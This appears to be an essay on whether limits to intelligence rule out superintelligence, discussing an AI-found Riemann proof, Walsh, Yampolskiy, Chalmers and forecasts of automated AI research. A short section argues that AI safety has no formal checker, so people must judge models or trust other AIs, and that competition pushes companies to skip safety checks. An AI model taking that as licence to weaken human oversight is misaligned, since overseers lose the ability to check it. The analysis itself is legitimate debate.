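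The medallists have a good case that a count of solved problems is a poor measure of what mathematics is for. If its goal is human understanding, it can advance only as fast as people learn, however good AI becomes. But someone who needs only a true theorem to build on doesn't have to wait for people to understand it. Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. That was nine days after the release, when mathematicians were still working out what the original proof meant. The extension assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that its code states them correctly.

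Understanding has also come faster than the first reactions suggested. Within five days, a team at Anthropic working with Claude cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about five working weeks instead of 24 years. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, and others have written accounts of more than 1,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. This mildly supports Deutsch, since much of the difficulty seems to have been length. But AI did much of the shortening and explaining, and no independent reviewer has fully checked the long accounts. Tao also warns in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a proof that AI has polished too heavily may be easy to read but hard to learn from.

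### AI research has no proof checker

An intelligence explosion doesn't require human understanding any more than Axiom Math's extension did. Developers already train networks they only partly understand, and a company can adopt a new training method as soon as it produces better scores.

Checking whether a new model will behave as people want is much harder. The obstacle is Buzzard's first question. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis in one line, but nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for an AI to be safe, so a checker has nothing to compare the model with. People have to judge the model's behaviour themselves or trust another AI to do it.

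Human understanding therefore limits safe progress more than it limits progress in general. A company that insisted on understanding each model before building the next would move at roughly the pace of its human checkers. If it dropped that requirement, it could move faster, but it would understand less about what it was building.

### Choosing to wait

Some institutions are deliberately keeping people involved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a Lean certificate isn't enough to win it. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can win, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted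 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who welcomed it, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

The Clay rules delay a prize, but anyone can use the theorem in the meantime. A requirement for human approval slows progress only if the people making that progress have to follow it. Mathematicians had an informal rule of this kind, that authors should understand a proof before they release it. Alpöge broke the rule and the proof spread, although Brian Conrad of Stanford called the breach "frankly completely outrageous", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

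AI companies could adopt a stricter rule for their own research, or governments could impose one. Unlike the speed of light, such a rule would last only as long as people chose to keep it, and competition would make that hard. In the earlier example, a company that skipped the 30-day checks would finish its tenth improvement while a rival that kept them was still on its second.

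## Does the existence of a limit show that superintelligence will not come?

A limit would rule out superintelligence only if it lay below the level superintelligence requires, and there is good evidence that human ability isn't close to any general ceiling. A ceiling far above human ability doesn't show that superintelligence will come either, because progress towards it could still be slow.

### The premise that does the work

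Sceptics who appeal to limits usually reason like this:

1. Intelligence has limits.
2. Those limits lie near the human level, or progress will stall before AI gets past it.
3. Therefore there will be no singularity.

The speed of light and Turing's theorem are enough to establish the first premise, that a limit exists, and few people on either side dispute it. But this premise would still be true if the limit were a billion times above human ability. The conclusion depends on the second premise, that the limit is too low to allow superintelligence, which needs its own evidence.

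The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* begins with bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of their dish. Its author, a computational neuroscientist by training, recognizes that the existence of a limit isn't enough, since one that applied only after AI had used up the universe's resources would come too late to help anyone. The post therefore argues that limits on computing power, algorithms, data, experiments and prediction will stop AI within about a factor of ten of human knowledge.

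That is the right thing to argue for, but later developments have weakened the evidence. The post relied on forecasts that Moore's law would end by about 2025, and in the comments the author doubted that much better algorithms remained to be found. Both computation per dollar and algorithms have kept improving. Near the end, the post also returns to the first premise, arguing that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth. One constraint is enough to keep growth from continuing forever, but the argument needs one that applies near the human level.

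### Walsh and Yampolskiy on where the limits lie

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against a singularity, by which he meant exponential growth in the intelligence of a machine that redesigns itself. He still expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. So even if all six arguments succeed, they rule out only this runaway growth, not AI that exceeds human intelligence.

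One of the six concerns the limits of intelligence. Besides the laws of physics, Walsh considers limits that arise from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a limit of this kind too. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to that limit, but little reason to think the limit must be far above it.

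This is a fair statement of ignorance, but it leaves the second premise unsupported, because not knowing where a limit lies is not evidence that it is near. Dunbar's number doesn't support the premise either, because it comes from a correlation with brain size, which implies that a bigger brain would have a higher limit.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies to all six arguments. He accepts that intelligence has limits but suggests that they may be too distant to have any visible effect on an intelligence explosion. He adds that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems. Neither Yampolskiy nor Walsh shows whether the limits are close or distant.

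They also disagree about falling returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system could improve itself for ever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that returns can fall for ever without imposing a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, although each term is smaller than the one before. But growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to matter much. This sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100. If each term were a generation of AI that took a day to build, AI would need 34 years to reach ten times its starting level, and in practice it would never reach a hundred times.

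Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving. In 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people still had to improve deep learning itself. Yampolskiy agreed that this was probably the best of the six objections. The objection is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research, though it is uncertain whether that share can sustain repeated self-improvement.

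### What Chalmers thinks could stop an explosion

Chalmers says Good's argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On his account, the thesis has to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase on some sensible scale, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. A limit above that level would not prevent superintelligence.

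Some obstacles would stop the loop itself from working. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, which he also doubts. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. If a 10 percent improvement is followed by improvements of 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Even then, he notes, a large increase in speed could make up for some of the missing intelligence.

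The loop might also work for one ability, such as programming, without improving the abilities people care about, such as making scientific discoveries or keeping the peace. Reed's argument about jobs that AI can't practise is a recent version of this worry. Finally, AI might be capable of an explosion, but a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed could prevent it. Chalmers thinks an explosion is most likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation, including active prevention by people, which doesn't depend on where the limit of intelligence lies.

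Thorstad argues that Chalmers's defence fails because it assumes implausible growth. Their dispute, too, is about whether returns diminish, and a distant limit wouldn't settle it.

### Could machines ever be larger than people?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, offers seven "proofs" that no machine will ever be larger than a person. Each resembles a serious argument against superhuman AI.

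| Why machines can't be larger than people | The argument about AI that it resembles |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how bodies grow | Nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it |
| "Largeness" has no single measure | Intelligence has no single measure |
| People can stand on chairs, so their size has no limit | Human minds are universal, so nothing can surpass them |
| Evolution taught people to fear large things | Fear of AI is a product of human psychology |
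| A machine plus a person is larger than the machine | People working with AI will always beat AI alone |
| No machine can be "larger than life" | No machine can truly understand anything |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem forbid it | Gödel's theorem shows that minds aren't machines |

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, makes the argument about measurement on his site The Technium, where he argues that intelligence isn't a single dimension and that its dimensions aren't infinite. But an AI could be better than people at nearly everything even if no single number captured its intelligence. Size isn't a single dimension either, since a lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, yet an ocean liner is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly unconvincing and considers it almost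 certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, but denies that the singularity is imminent. Chalmers shows that Good's loop can work without a single measure of intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, helps to build systems with more of that ability and has some connection to the others.

The argument about people and machines together is even weaker when applied to intelligence than to size, because a person always adds volume to a machine but doesn't always add skill. For example, a grandmaster who overrules a modern chess program usually makes its play worse.

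None of the seven arguments concerns the rate of progress, so the satire misses the best reasons for doubt, such as diminishing returns, slow experiments and Walsh's point about learning to improve. Garfinkel and colleagues can also count on readers knowing that some machines, such as cranes, are larger than people, whereas no AI yet outperforms people across the board. The satire shows that some arguments against superintelligence are bad, but their conclusion could still be true.

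A good argument for a limit on size would instead include a mechanism and a number. Someone ten times as tall as a normal person, with the same proportions, would weigh 1,000 times as much. The cross-section of their bones would be only 100 times as large, so each square centimetre would carry ten times the load, and their legs would probably break. This argument applies only to bodies made of bone, which is why cranes can be so much taller than people. To show that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, someone would need a similar mechanism that applied to machines as well as brains.

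### Why the human level is probably not a ceiling

The known constraints on brains, such as their small supply of energy, mostly don't apply to machines. Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre can be as large as its owners can afford. Neurons fire roughly 1 to 100 times a second, as a reader pointed out in reply to *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, while processors run at billions of cycles a second.

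People also differ widely in ability, although their brains have about the same size, power supply and basic design. In Chalmers's example, a fairly small difference in the ability to design things separates Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. If differences that barely change a brain's size or energy use can matter that much, the typical brain isn't at a ceiling. The most able people might be, but nobody has given a reason why the ceiling should lie exactly there.

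AI is already better than people at chess and at proving some theorems. But on tasks where people are close to the best possible performance, even a superintelligence would be only slightly better.

### Do fast copies add up to superintelligence?

Even if no AI ever became more intelligent than a human expert, AI might still exceed human ability through speed and numbers. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. An AI can read several books in seconds, keep far more in its working memory than a person can, and think faster when it moves to a computer with faster chips. Its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, whereas each human expert takes decades to train. Copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their networks.

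We can test whether this is enough against their standard for superintelligence, which is to outdo ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. In ten years, thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would put in as much in one year. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and the 30-fold speed comes from Davidson and Houlden's scenario. So, measured in hours of work, AI could reach this standard without being more skilled than any individual expert.

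Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. He adapts an idea of Vinge's to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. That seems right about dogs, but human-level minds gain much more from extra time and from having other minds to work with. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet in that time people have gone from stone tools to particle accelerators by working in groups and passing on what they learned.

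The more serious difficulty is that one hour of work can't always replace another. Human teams benefit from different kinds of people, while copies of a model share its blind spots. If each of 10,000 independent experts has a one in a thousand chance of thinking of a crucial idea, someone almost certainly will, but 10,000 copies of a model that can't produce the idea are no better than one. Developers can give the copies different training and instructions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of similar models can gain this way.

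Delays outside the computer also limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast cuts the nine years to less than four months, but the whole project still takes 1.3 years. That is about 7.7 times as fast, short of the tenfold speed-up. More copies help only if they can divide the thinking further or run the experiments in parallel.

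Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, raises a deeper doubt with his hypothesis of an *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mostly from material in which people have already described the world with concepts such as force and cause, so they may be unable to form new concepts of that kind from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. Copies of a model with this limitation could do an enormous amount of work within existing sciences without founding a new one.

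But no individual from before Newton's time could have worked out general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries of mathematics and experiment. A fair test would give the model time, many copies and a way to run experiments. Patel has suggested measuring progress in a similar way, by how quickly an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

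Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of very fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. The case is strong for work that a group can divide up and check, such as software and much of mathematics. It is much weaker for work that needs new concepts or slow experiments, and superintelligence has to cover a very broad range of tasks. Speed and copying would almost certainly take AI past any individual expert, but might not be enough for it to surpass whole fields of experts at everything.

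### A distant ceiling doesn't make progress fast

Some people who expect a singularity make the opposite mistake of inferring that AI will advance quickly because today's computers are so far from the limits of physics. Airliners are also far from a physical limit, since they fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yet they cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s, because flying faster takes too much fuel.

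The logistic equation gives the same result, since a higher ceiling brings growth closer to k, the rate it would have without a limit, but doesn't change k, which could be enormous or zero. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a higher ceiling prolongs any acceleration, but its height doesn't determine whether the returns to research start high enough for progress to accelerate.

Yampolskiy comes close to this mistake when he argues that if intelligence can be improved, a superintelligent system will improve it. A possible improvement could still take centuries. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* has the reverse problem. It surveys limits from biology, mathematics and physics and concludes that self-improvement would be laborious, though faster than human research. A reader replied that the post argued convincingly that limits exist but gave no strong argument about how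 fast or how far AI could go.

### What forecasters disagree about

Forecasts made in November 2026 depend mostly on the speed of progress and hardly at all on ceilings. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Matching the best experts is a lower bar than outperforming tens of thousands of experts together.

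Part of his evidence is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

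Patel's other main reason is mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want a method that works, even if no one can explain why. The results in mathematics are a good reason to expect rapid progress on well-defined research problems. They are weaker evidence that automated AI research will lead to expertise in every field, because a shortage of practice and outside feedback could still cause delays.

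Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the chance of an explosion by then above 50 percent.

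Erdil knows the physical limits well, having helped estimate how much more efficient today's kind of transistor could become. But his doubts, like those he and Barnett raised in 2025, are about the feedback loop. He thinks it might fizzle out early with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either one justified serious planning. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
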